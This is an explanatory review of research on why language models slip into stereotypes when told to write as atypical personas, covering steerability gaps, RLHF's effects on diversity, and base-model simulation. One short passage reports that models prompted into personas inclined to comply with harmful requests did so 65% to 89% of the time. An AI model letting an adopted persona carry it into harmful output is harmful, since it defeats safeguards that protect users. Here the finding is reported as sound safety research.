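# Why language models revert to stereotypes when given atypical personas

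## Background and the design of the 2024 experiment

Persona steering means instructing a large language model to write as a particular kind of person would. These models produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to follow a prompt. The persona is a short description of that person in the prompt, such as a political liberal who wants a larger military. Social scientists use personas to rerun experiments and opinion surveys on simulated respondents. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) lists further uses in education, product design, psychology, healthcare and law.

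Many of these uses assume that a model can write as an unusual member of a group about as well as it can write as a typical one. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, tested that assumption with personas drawn from US survey data. They found that models were, on average, 9.7 percentage points less reliable at following the instruction when a persona's traits seldom go together.

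### What researchers knew by early 2024

Much of the earlier evidence came from multiple-choice questions. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine language models' answers to 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel with those of 60 US demographic groups. With no persona in the prompt, the OpenAI models trained on human feedback came closest to respondents who were liberal, well educated and well paid. Naming a group in the prompt moved most models modestly towards that group's answers, but did not remove the differences in how well a model matched different groups. One model, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which roughly reflects the most common answer among Democrats but leaves out those who disagree.

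Each persona in that work had only one label, such as Democrat or Jewish, so the results could not show what happens when a second trait conflicts with the first. Santurkar and colleagues also left open whether the multiple-choice results would hold when models write free text, which is how most people use them.

Cheng and colleagues studied free text and asked when a simulated person becomes a caricature. They count a simulation as a caricature if a reader or a classifier can tell its text apart from what the model writes for an unspecified "person", and if the text exaggerates the group's defining features at the expense of the topic. For example, when the topic was computers and electronics, GPT-4 wrote about identity and activism for a nonbinary persona, but about computers for an unspecified person. Political groups, nonbinary people and most of the non-white groups tested were caricatured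 most. One remedy they proposed was to give personas several facets instead of one, and Liu and colleagues used personas of that kind in their experiment.

They also wanted to know whether a model's training affects how well it can be steered. Developers start from a base model, which has learnt only to continue text, and then fine-tune it in one or more of these ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers, usually ones that people or a stronger model wrote to sample requests.
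- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's choices between rival answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the language model then trains towards answers that the reward model rates highly.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of data, pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, but has no separate reward model. It adjusts the language model directly, so that the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

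### How common atypical people are

Liu and colleagues ran the study because people with mixed views are not rare. From Pew's 2021 survey of political values, they calculated that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. Holding one belief out of ten is a lenient test of mixed views, and a little over half hold none. But the figure leaves out moderates, whose views are presumably more mixed still.

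Pew Research Center's *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (2021), the report on that same survey, similarly concluded that many Americans do not fit easily into either party's coalition. The pattern persisted in Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues (2026), also titled *Beyond Red vs. Blue*, which sorted 10,357 adults into nine groups by their answers to 30 questions. The five groups with mixed values made up a majority of the public. Views on immigration are especially likely to depart from the usual left-right divide. In the largest left-leaning group, 74% said that secure borders were extremely or very important. In one of the right-leaning groups, only 27% wanted a national effort to deport undocumented immigrants.

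### From survey answers to personas

Each persona in the experiment combines one demographic label with one stance, meaning a position on a single issue. Liu and colleagues define an incongruous persona as one in which a trait makes the other traits less likely. They determine this by comparing survey rates. If conservatives choose a stance less often than liberals do, a conservative who holds it is incongruous and a liberal who holds it is congruous. A stance can therefore count as incongruous for a group even when most of the group holds it, as long as the opposite group holds it more often.

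The labels came in three pairs: liberal and conservative, white and black, male and female. For each pair the researchers picked twenty stances from Pew surveys on the relevant subject (political values, race, or gender and leadership). They took the two answers at opposite ends of a question's scale and turned each into a stance, counting respondents who gave a milder answer on the same side as supporters too. They then ranked the stances by how far the two groups differed and kept those with large differences, subject to several filters:

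- They dropped questions that Pew had put to only one of the groups.
- They dropped stances that more than 75% or fewer than 25% of respondents agreed with, as not controversial enough.
- They dropped stances that fewer than 5% of a group agreed with.
- They dropped near-duplicates of stances already on the list.

The 5% rule matters most for interpreting the results because it ensures that every incongruous persona describes a kind of person the survey found, at a rate of at least one in twenty. Without the rule, a model's failure on such a persona might only mean that the persona was self-contradictory or almost non-existent.

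One of the political questions was about the priority for dealing with illegal immigration. Its two opposing answers became the stances "advocates for a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants" and a preference for better border security and stronger enforcement. Liberals in the survey were more likely than conservatives to choose the citizenship answer, so a liberal who favours citizenship is a congruous persona and a conservative who favours it is an incongruous one. For the enforcement stance, the conservative is congruous and the liberal is incongruous.

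### From prompts to 105,000 statements

Each stance appeared in five prompts. For the citizenship stance, one prompt gave the stance with no demographic label, two described a liberal who holds it, and two described a conservative who holds it. In each pair, one prompt put the label first and the other put the stance first, to check whether wording alone changes the outcome. Every prompt asked for statements that the person described would agree with and that other people would not.

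Liu and colleagues collected 50 statements per prompt from each model, or 250 per stance. With 60 stances and seven models, the total was 105,000 statements. They sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's ordinary randomness in place, after finding that lower temperatures did not make the models noticeably easier to steer. They discarded fragments and garbled text.

Six of the seven models are fine-tuned from Llama 2. They are Llama 2-Chat, trained with RLHF, and two versions of Tulu 2, one trained with SFT and the other with DPO, each at 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Their shared base makes the training methods easier to compare, but the comparison is imperfect because Llama 2-Chat and Tulu 2 were fine-tuned on different data. The seventh model is the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. The researchers excluded GPT-4 because they needed it as the judge, and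 models tend to favour their own output.

### The steerability score and its judge

GPT-4 classified each statement as more likely to support either the stance in the prompt or its opposite. The steerability score is the percentage of statements that GPT-4 assigned to the stance in the prompt. If the prompt described a conservative who favours a path to citizenship and the model wrote a statement supporting tougher enforcement, that statement counted as a failure. The congruity gap is the score for congruous personas minus the score for incongruous ones.

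On the citizenship stance, the RLHF models scored 92.2%, the DPO models 88.4% and the SFT models 82.0%, averaging the two sizes of each. On the enforcement stance, they scored 79.8%, 88.4% and 84.0%, respectively. The paper labels these as scores for the stance without any demographic, but the full set of political scores matches the average over all five prompts almost exactly, so the labeled scores probably mix congruous and incongruous personas.

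The judge has to assign every statement to one side or the other, even an irrelevant one, so a model that wrote only irrelevant text would score near 50% if the judge's guesses split evenly. The score also measures only the stance. A model that ignored the word "conservative" and simply argued for citizenship would get full marks, so a high score on an incongruous persona is no evidence that the model wrote a believable conservative. A low score does show that adding the label interfered with expressing the stance, as long as the same stance scores well without the label.

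To check GPT-4's labels, Liu and colleagues had crowdworkers label 1,200 statements, 100 for each of twelve stances, with three sets of labels per stance. The workers all lived in the United States and had voted in a presidential election. GPT-4's labels matched theirs with an F1 score of 96.3% and a Cohen's kappa of 0.808.

F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Precision is the share of statements GPT-4 assigned to a stance that the humans also assigned to it, and recall is the share of statements the humans assigned to the stance that GPT-4 also found. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It subtracts the agreement rate expected by chance from the observed rate, then divides the result by one minus the chance rate. The correction matters here because most statements support the stance in the prompt. If two raters each assigned 90% of statements to that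 stance at random, they would agree 82% of the time and reach an F1 of about 90%, but their kappa would be zero. The kappa of 0.808 is therefore more informative than the F1 score, and it is a good result. Kappa could be much lower on single stances. For the preference for a larger government, it was only 0.425, although F1 was 0.946.

### Weak spots in the human check

The annotators often disagreed with one another. Average kappa between pairs ranged from 0.06 to 0.59, depending on the stance. Kappa partly exaggerates the disagreement, because a few differences can pull it close to zero when nearly every statement gets the same label. The annotators could also answer "Ambiguous", an option GPT-4 did not have. Still, even the highest kappa is only moderate, so the human labels are a less reliable benchmark than the headline agreement suggests.

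The citizenship stance on immigration had the lowest F1 of the twelve stances, at 0.876. One statement in the sample supported letting undocumented immigrants become citizens, but only after a rigorous background check and a large fine. GPT-4 labelled it as the citizenship stance. The human annotators thought the conditions made it more typical of someone who wants stricter enforcement, and it is hard to say that either reading is wrong.

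The sample was also easier to label than the full set of statements, because Liu and colleagues left out statements marked as ambiguous and all those from the two SFT models, whose statements were sometimes less related to the stance. Those two models produced 30,000 of the 105,000 statements, and comparisons between SFT and the other training methods rely on GPT-4's unchecked labels for them. The labelling form may also have slightly raised agreement with GPT-4, because annotators had to write a justification when they disagreed, which made agreeing less work.

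A more serious gap for a study of stereotypes is that the researchers reported agreement by model and by stance, but not separately for congruous and incongruous personas. Models often stated the persona's label, opening with phrases such as "As a politically conservative individual". If that label influenced how GPT-4 judged the stance, GPT-4 would wrongly score some incongruous statements as failing to express the assigned stance, and the congruity gap would look larger than it is. The published figures don't show that this happened, but the human check, as reported, can't rule it out.

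## How far atypical personas slipped, and why

In the 2024 experiment, all seven models followed an assigned stance less reliably when it clashed with the persona's political or racial label, and six did when it clashed with the gender label. Developers have since replaced these 2023 models, so the figures below aren't estimates for current models.

### The gap by topic and model

The average steerability scores, in percent, were:

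| Topic | No label | Congruous persona | Incongruous persona | Congruity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 | 16.6 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 | 7.9 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 | 4.7 |

The headline figure of 9.7 is the mean of the last column, (16.6 + 7.9 + 4.7) / 3. Liu and colleagues write it as "9.7%", but it is a difference in percentage points. The gaps it averages also vary widely by topic, with the political gap more than three times the gender gap.

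Models differed as much as topics did. These are the congruity gaps for each model, in percentage points:

| Model | Politics | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16.5 | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 15.6 | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 14.7 | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 70B | 9.1 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 24.0 | 12.1 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 2 SFT 70B | 10.7 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Tulu 2 SFT 7B | 26.2 | 10.8 | 7.2 |

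The small SFT version of Tulu 2 slipped furthest, from 90.0% on congruous political personas to 63.8% on incongruous ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo had no gap on gender beyond sampling error, but on politics it fell from 100% to 83.5%, a drop that a test on gender alone would have missed. In the Tulu family, the 70-billion-parameter models had less than half the political gap of the 7-billion ones, but size made almost no difference to Llama 2-Chat.

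The paper gives margins of error of about two points or less for these scores. Margins that narrow come from treating the 2,000 statements behind each score as independent draws. They don't account for the choice of stances. With only twenty stances per topic, a different twenty could have moved the gap by more than two points.

The political gap appears across many stances, though. Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of persona in each of the 140 pairings of a model with a political stance. The scores differed significantly in 101 of them (72%), where chance alone would produce about seven. Another 16 differed by at least five points without reaching significance. The gap was also larger for more divisive stances, meaning those on which the two groups' support differed more in the survey. Divisiveness accounted for about a third of the variation in the gap across stances (R² = 0.325).

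### Matching labels barely helped

Congruous personas also have a second trait, and they did about as well as personas with no label. So clashing labels probably don't lower scores just because a second trait makes the prompt harder to follow. On politics, a matching label raised scores by about one point, while a clashing label lowered them by about sixteen. On race and gender, a matching label didn't raise scores.

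Differences in how hard the stances are to express can't explain the gap either. Each stance appeared with both labels of its pair, so a stance that a model expresses badly lowers both averages. The stances also came in opposing pairs, so each label was congruous about half the time. The gap therefore reflects the combination of label and stance.

Even with a clashing political label, about three in four statements supported the assigned stance. Of the 24 in every hundred that didn't, about eight would have failed without the label, so the label accounts for about 16. The models therefore reverted to stereotype in only a minority of statements.

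Liu and colleagues also checked whether a model's default opinions predict how well it can be steered. They gave each model the original Pew question without a persona, computed the probability of each answer, and compared the model's preferred answer with the stance it expressed more reliably in free text. The two agreed 51.5% of the time; chance would give 50%. Across models and stances, the probability of an answer explained 1.8% of the variation in steerability (R² = 0.018).

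Some of that weakness is probably noise. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored close to 100% on most stances, and when two scores are both near the ceiling, which one is higher is largely luck. Still, the result partly answers the question that Santurkar and colleagues left open in 2023. A multiple-choice survey was a poor guide to which stances these models would express badly in free text.

### Overgeneralising from the label

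Liu and colleagues suggest that models overgeneralise from the label. Most conservatives hold certain views, for example, so the word "conservative" would make those views more likely in the output, even when the prompt assigns the opposite view. They did not test this hypothesis directly.

A small calculation with odds shows what the hypothesis would predict. It is only an illustration, because it applies to averages over many stances and several models. Suppose a model treats the stated stance and the label as two separate clues about which side the person is on. Each clue then multiplies the odds:

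- With no label, let the odds in favour of the stated stance be 12 to 1. That gives a score of 12/13, or 92%.
- A clashing label that cuts the odds fourfold leaves 3 to 1, or 75%.
- A matching label of the same strength raises them fourfold, to 48 to 1, or 98%.

The first two figures are close to the political scores of 91.6% and 75.9%, but the third is higher than the 92.5% that congruous personas actually scored. The same thing happens on the other topics. If we estimate the label's strength from the incongruous scores, congruous personas should have scored about 94% on race and 88% on gender. Their actual scores were roughly five points lower on both.

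(A model that took the prompt literally would not weigh clues at all, since the prompt already says what the person believes. On this hypothesis, the mistake is to treat a stated fact as a strong hint.)

The hypothesis could still be true despite the missing gain if something kept scores from rising. Off-topic text could have done this. If 14% of statements had nothing to do with the stance and the judge split them evenly, no score could exceed 93%, however well the label matched the stance. Some stances also seem to have confused the models regardless of the label. Average scores ranged from 48% to 60%, depending on the training method, for the view that women's lack of interest is *not* a reason so few of them hold top business jobs. Scores were similar for the view that female candidates are *not* held to higher standards. The models may have lost track of the negation. GPT-3.5-Turbo could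 not improve on politics because it scored 100% without a label. That score also suggests that neither the judge nor the political stances limited scores, so any cap on the other models' political scores probably came from what they wrote.

With a cap, the averages are consistent with overgeneralisation, but they also fit a second account, in which a clash between label and stance disrupts the instruction while a match has no effect. The link with divisiveness fits both accounts, since a label that reveals more about a person's stance also clashes more sharply with an atypical one. The second account has at least some anecdotal support. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that a model refused to adopt a persona with "contradictory elements", which included having no education and working as an accountant. A model that takes an unusual combination for an error in the prompt might, in other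 cases, correct it without saying so.

### Whether the failures were stereotypes

The scoring method may make failures look more stereotypical than they were. The judge has to choose between two stances, so every failure on an incongruous persona counts as support for the stance more typical of the group. A vague statement can be scored the same as one that demands tougher border enforcement, or it can count as a success.

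However, if the judge split vague statements evenly, a clashing label would have to turn nearly a third of all statements from clearly supportive to vague for vagueness alone to produce the sixteen-point political gap. That seems like a lot, though nobody has counted the vague statements.

A harder objection is that a real person with mixed views might also hedge. A conservative who favours a path to citizenship could easily want background checks and fines attached, as in the statement on which GPT-4 and the human annotators disagreed. The prompt encourages this by asking for statements that set the person apart. Some of the statements that lowered a model's score may have portrayed the person accurately.

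Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reducing opinions to two opposing positions can itself contribute to stereotyped output. The survey rates also don't match the wording of the prompts. A persona might believe that the military should be "greatly reduced", but the rate used to select that stance also counted people who wanted it reduced somewhat. People who hold the view as worded may therefore be rarer than the 5% minimum implies, and a model would have seen fewer examples of them.

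When the model did support the assigned stance, giving a persona an unexpected view reduced caricature, as Cheng and colleagues had hoped. Statements for incongruous personas exaggerated the group's features less than those for congruous ones (0.114 against 0.146, on a measure adapted from their work). Even after the researchers removed openings that named the persona's label, however, a classifier could still tell these statements from unlabelled ones with the same stance 65.5% of the time.

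### Exaggerated differences between groups

Later work makes it more plausible that models give labels too much weight. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves on a scale, usually from 1 to 7, and respondents had also guessed where each party stood. The researchers asked six models to place the parties on the same scales, 20 times each.

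On average, the models' answers put the parties further apart than the members' own answers or the human guesses did. On defence spending, where 7 means a great increase, Republicans' own answers averaged 4.69 and Democrats' averaged 3.68, a gap of about one point. Human guesses were 5.12 and 3.63. GPT-4 gave 6.05 and 3.0, a gap of about three points.

Jeoung and colleagues express the exaggeration as a number, γ, defined by

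predicted Republican mean = (1 + γ) × actual Republican mean − γ × actual Democratic mean.

A γ of 0 means the prediction is accurate, and a γ of 1 means it overshoots by the full real difference between the parties. Averaged over the ten questions, γ was 0.44 for human guesses and between 0.59 and 1.66 for the models. γ varied so much from question to question that the ranking of the models means little.

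In the study, the underlying error is called the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging a group by what sets it apart. An answer is representative of Republicans if it is much more common among them than among Democrats, even if few Republicans give it. On defence spending, the most common Republican answer was 4, the middle of the scale. The most representative was 6, which Republicans chose 2.36 times as often as Democrats. GPT-4's average was almost exactly 6.

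This suggests amending Liu and colleagues' hypothesis, which relies on what most members of a group think. If models were pulled towards a group's distinctive views, they would also slip on incongruous stances that most of the group holds.

But the models in this study described a party rather than speaking as one of its members. A party's platform may be more extreme than its voters' views. The survey data also span 1948 to 2020, so a model's description of today's parties could look exaggerated beside answers from decades ago. Describing a group and speaking as a member can produce very different results. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), classifiers could identify the social group from GPT-4o mini's predictions of group members' answers more than 90% of the time in several domains. When the model answered directly as a persona,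 the classifiers did little better than chance in most domains.

There is evidence, though, that models also exaggerate the effect of political labels in role-play. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), four models answered survey questions as people with given demographics. Political leaning explained up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers about confidence in banks, compared with about 1.5% in real people's answers.

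If the explicit label causes the effect, conveying a person's identity in another way should weaken it. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that signalling identity through a name, or setting up the persona through an interview, lowered the share of stereotyped self-descriptions in every model. This is only indirect support, because self-descriptions are not stances on issues.

### What a political label changes inside a model

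In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told eight models to respond either as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican. They recorded the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, for 9,493 common words. To build a scale such as good–bad, they took ten pairs of opposites and averaged the differences between the activations for the two words in each pair. A word's position on the scale is how closely its activations point in the direction of that average. They built 33 scales this way, including liberal–conservative, and rebuilt them under each persona.

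In Llama 3.1 8B, the main model, a word's position on the liberal–conservative scale was almost uncorrelated with its position on the good–bad scale when there was no persona (0.02). Words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" under the liberal persona (a correlation of 0.75), while words nearer "conservative" were nearer "good" under the conservative persona (0.79).

Associations that were less obviously political also shifted. The conservative persona associated "hard", rather than "soft", more closely with "good" and "strong". The differences between the two personas were similar across all eight models (average correlation 0.84). They also resembled the differences between simpler word models that the researchers trained separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails (correlation 0.64).

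The model's behaviour changed along with these shifts. When the researchers pushed its activations along one scale, its ratings of words on other scales also moved. The active persona's associations predicted those movements better than the opposite persona's did (correlations of 0.59 versus 0.44 for the liberal persona, and 0.74 versus 0.57 for the conservative one).

A change this broad could explain why one word in a prompt affects answers on issues the prompt never links to that word. The resemblance to partisan text suggests why the effect might be too strong, because people who write campaign emails presumably hold more consistent views than people who tick "conservative" in a survey.

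The study came closest to a clash between persona and opinion when the researchers tested contested actions that they expected conservatives to endorse. They used classifiers of moral acceptability that they had trained on uncontroversial actions with no persona. Depending on the classifier, the median probability of "acceptable" was between 3% and 21% under the liberal persona and between 67% and 97% under the conservative one. So the activations for the same action shifted with the persona's political label. But the personas were only reacting to these actions, and no prompt told a liberal persona to favour one.

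Neither Jeoung and colleagues nor Kozlowski and colleagues tested a persona whose stance conflicts with its label. Their results make it plausible that a label brings a whole set of views with it, but they leave open whether an explicit stance can override those views, and whether a failure to override them caused the slips of 2024. A direct test would repeat the activation measurements on a conservative who favours a path to citizenship, and compare the statements that kept the stance with those that lost it.

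## How RLHF changed steering and the range of views

Training on human preferences made the Llama 2 models better at expressing an assigned stance. With no demographic label in the prompt, the SFT models scored 81.1% on average, the DPO models 87.8% and the RLHF models 90.3%. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to better instruction-following in general. But the training did little to close the gap between typical and atypical personas, and the models' statements became more alike.

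### Liberal stances gained more

RLHF improved steering toward some stances more than others. The score for the view that legal same-sex marriage is very good for society rose from 71.6% under SFT to 87.0% under RLHF, while the score for the view that it is very bad stayed at 76.8%. For other pairs of opposing stances, both scores changed together. For example, the RLHF models scored 8.8 points higher than the SFT models on both greatly increasing and greatly reducing the military.

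Averaging the published scores for the ten political stances on each side gives these percentages:

| Stances more common among | SFT | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 78.4 | 84.3 | 89.4 |
| Conservatives | 82.1 | 86.1 | 85.8 |

(These scores seem to pool prompts with and without labels, so they run lower than the averages above.)

The SFT models did slightly better on conservative stances than on liberal ones, while the RLHF models did better on liberal stances. Part of the gain on liberal stances therefore made up for a lower starting point. Liu and colleagues think the uneven gains come largely from controversial social stances, such as opposition to same-sex marriage. They also found larger gains on stances that women hold more often than men do.

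Llama 2-Chat and Tulu 2 learnt from different data, so comparing them can't show whether RLHF caused the liberal tilt. The nearest thing to a clean comparison is between the SFT and DPO versions of Tulu 2, because the DPO version is the SFT version plus a further round of training on preference pairs. From SFT to DPO, liberal stances gained 5.9 points and conservative ones 4.0. On same-sex marriage, the "very bad" view gained more than the "very good" one (4.8 points against 2.8). Most of the tilt therefore appears only in Llama 2-Chat, where the training data could explain it as well as the method could.

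### The gap for atypical personas remained

On politics, preference training did not consistently close the congruity gap. Of the three training methods, RLHF left the largest gap at 70 billion parameters and the smallest at 7 billion. DPO's gap was about two points smaller than SFT's at each size, which is within the margin of error for a difference between two gaps (roughly three points, based on the published margins).

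Averaged over all three topics and both sizes, the gap hardly moved:

| Average score (%) | SFT | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congruous personas | 82.0 | 87.4 | 89.6 |
| Incongruous personas | 71.3 | 76.8 | 79.6 |
| Congruity gap (points) | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.0 |

Preference-trained models expressed atypical personas' stances more reliably than SFT models did. They improved about as much on typical personas, so the bias between the two groups of personas was still about ten points.

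### More repetitive statements

Liu and colleagues measured the variety of the statements that kept the assigned stance in two ways:

- **Semantic diversity** is the average distance in meaning between statements a model generates from the same prompt. A small language model turns each statement into a vector, and the distance between two statements is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors.
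- **Entailment diversity** relies on a classifier that estimates whether one statement contradicts or implies another. Each pair scores the probability of contradiction minus the probability of implication, so the measure runs from −1 to 1, and low values mean repetition.

The diversity scores fell as steerability rose:

| Model | Semantic diversity | Entailment diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 SFT 70B | 0.535 | 0.055 |
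| Tulu 2 SFT 7B | 0.522 | 0.046 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 70B | 0.478 | 0.044 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 0.431 | −0.010 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.415 | −0.052 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.353 | −0.094 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.186 | −0.450 |

Within Tulu 2, DPO lowered semantic diversity by 11% in the large model and 17% in the small one, so differences between model families do not fully explain the narrowing. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the easiest model to steer and by far the most repetitive.

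Some of the SFT models' variety may not reflect a wider range of views, because they wrote more off-topic text. The judge had to choose a side, so it would have counted some of that text as support for the stance. The study also lacks a human benchmark, since it did not measure how much the reasons of fifty people who want a larger military, for example, would vary, though presumably they would.

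Models wrote slightly less varied statements for atypical personas than for typical ones (semantic diversity of 0.416 against 0.431). The statements for atypical personas also scored lower on exaggeration, which places each statement between text typical of the group and text typical of the stance. The lower scores mean that these statements were further from text typical of the group, and so less of a caricature.

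### Comparing models with real people

Later studies add the human benchmark and test base models, which Liu and colleagues did not. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) follows one model family from the Llama 3.1 70B base model through SFT, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning. It reports the ratio of the spread of the model's survey answers to the spread of real people's, so 1 is a perfect match. The base model's answers varied too much, with ratios of 1.21 for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations and 1.22 for others. After SFT, they varied less than people's, with ratios of 0.81 and 0.43. The gap between the two groups persisted through the later stages.

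So a large loss of variety can occur before any preference training. A comparison that starts from SFT models, as the 2024 one did, would not measure that loss.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions, which had been fine-tuned into assistants, on 59 Pew questions about the economy. In one task, each model repeatedly answered in free text as an individual respondent, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's answer options. In all three pairs, the base model's answers were closer to the human distribution, both for the public as a whole and for each of six groups.

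Post-trained models also exaggerated the differences between groups about twofold, much as Jeoung and colleagues had found when models described the parties. Base models instead shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size. This hints that post-training strengthens the influence of a label, though Grief-Albert and colleagues did not test labels that clash with a stance.

The result reversed in the second task, which asked models for the percentage of people who would choose each answer. Post-trained models were generally more accurate, although the smallest pair was nearly tied. A model can therefore estimate the distribution of opinion accurately and still fail to reproduce it when answering as one person after another.

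This distinction helps explain why Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, found more in favour of assistants. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets of human answers, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas, and scores a model's predicted distribution Q against the human distribution P. In simplified form, the score is

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)),

where U gives every answer the same probability. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a uniform guess scores 0. Of the 45 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with 40.8, while the best base model reached only 15.9.

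But Hu and colleagues asked the assistants to state percentages, while they read the base models' answers from the probabilities those models gave to each option. Each method suits its type of model, but the comparison changes the task along with the training. It also tests the assistants on estimating opinion, the task at which Grief-Albert and colleagues found them strongest.

Across 13 pairs of models in *SimBench*, instruction tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where most people gave the same answer. The gain shrank as disagreement grew and became a loss on the most divided questions. Hu and colleagues estimate that tuning directly added 6.46 points, probably through better instruction-following, and lowered scores by 1.74 points by making the predicted distributions less varied, for a net gain on this benchmark.

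The models were still worse at simulating particular groups than at simulating the general population. The five leading models scored about five points lower on average when given people's politics, and about one point lower when given their gender. The benchmark deliberately used questions on which groups differ most, so the usual drop is probably smaller.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) examines behaviour rather than opinions, using about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in behavioural experiments. It measures the probability each model gave to what participants actually did. Post-training consistently lowered this probability, but only slightly, with an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models. In the Qwen family, the effect grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the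 base models improved.

Fine-tuning does not always have this effect. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on people's choices in experiments, and it predicted behaviour better than it had before fine-tuning, even on tasks it had not trained on. The effect seems to depend more on what a model learns to imitate or maximise than on whether it is fine-tuned.

### Why assistants sound alike

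Hu and colleagues point to the mathematics of RLHF. Pretraining heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to something people do write, which pushes it to cover many views. RLHF instead favours answers that score well, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. The ideal result of that trade-off is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives two reasons for a view equally often, and the reward model scores one of them higher by 2.2β. Since exp(2.2) is about 9, the trained model would give that reason nine times as often as the other. A modest preference among raters can thus push a perfectly good argument almost out of sight.

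This can't explain the variety lost during SFT, which involves no reward. Imitating a narrow set of example answers could also reduce variety, especially if most of them are written in the voice of a helpful assistant.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found traces of that voice inside three post-trained models. They had the models play 275 characters, averaged the activations for each character, and identified the main direction along which these averages differed. In every model, roles such as consultant and evaluator were towards one end, and fantastical or bohemian characters were towards the other. The model's default assistant was close to the consultants' end.

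Moving the activations away from that end made models more likely to take on a role fully. When Qwen 3 32B was prompted to act as an economist and asked about its origins, it named its developer, Alibaba. After the researchers shifted its activations, it described being born in São Paulo.

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model may therefore simulate people indirectly, for example by answering as an assistant playing a Republican rather than as a Republican. This would fit both the exaggerated group differences and the uniform answers. They also acknowledge a simpler possibility, that post-training just makes outputs less random.

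Prompts can overcome the pull towards the assistant. When Lu and colleagues prompted models to adopt a persona likely to comply with harmful requests, the models gave harmful responses 65% to 89% of the time. Part of the axis predates post-training, since pushing base models in the same direction made them write more like therapists and consultants. The experiments did not measure political opinions, so the link to stereotyped survey answers remains a hypothesis.

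### Life stories instead of labels

If assistants simulate varied people poorly, researchers could start from base models instead. Kang (2026) makes the fullest case for this in *User Simulation via Language Models*, a dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley. A base model learns to continue text by a vast number of authors, whereas an assistant told to play a user follows its own idea of how a user should behave. On this view, many reported failures of "language models" as simulated people come from using assistants instead of base models.

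Kang compared base and post-trained models from several families on five collections of conversations. One test measured how well each model predicted what people had actually written. On Reddit, the predictions of the base version of Qwen3-14B were about as uncertain as a choice among 13 equally likely next pieces of text, compared with 86 for the post-trained version. The change was much smaller for Mistral-Small, from about 11 to 13. Base models also wrote more varied replies than post-trained models. Kang kept most of that variety by having a base model write several replies and an assistant choose one without editing it.

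A base model has not learnt to follow instructions, so it needs another way to take on a persona. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) gave base models long life stories in the form of interviews. Base models had written the stories, and an assistant model had rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones. The researchers then matched the invented people to real survey respondents by demographics.

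One test used a Pew survey in which Democrats and Republicans rated both parties on traits such as honesty and intelligence. Among real respondents, the two parties' average ratings of Democrats differed by 1.63 points. Mistral-Small, a base model, produced a difference of only 0.05 when prompted with a list of demographic facts and 1.02 when prompted with life stories. A system built on the assistant model GPT-4o came closer, at 1.26. However, its answers varied too little within each party, while Mistral-Small's answers with life stories varied too much. The typical spread within a party, calculated by dividing each difference by its reported effect size, was about 0.74 for people, 0.35 for the GPT-4o system and 1.02 for Mistral-Small with life stories.

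This does not isolate the effect of post-training, because GPT-4o is a different model and was prompted differently. More detail does not always help. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) built personas from film reviews, shopping histories and unrelated surveys, but they rarely beat a single demographic label. Personas built from a person's other answers to the same survey did better. The main simulations used an assistant, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so these results don't refute the case for base models. Binz and colleagues did test base models, and found that adding facts such as age, nationality and education barely improved predictions of what an individual would do.

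None of these studies tested a base model with a persona whose stance conflicts with its label. Mistral-Small responded weakly to demographic facts, which suggests that a base model might avoid the stereotype, and score high on steerability, simply because the label has little effect on its output.

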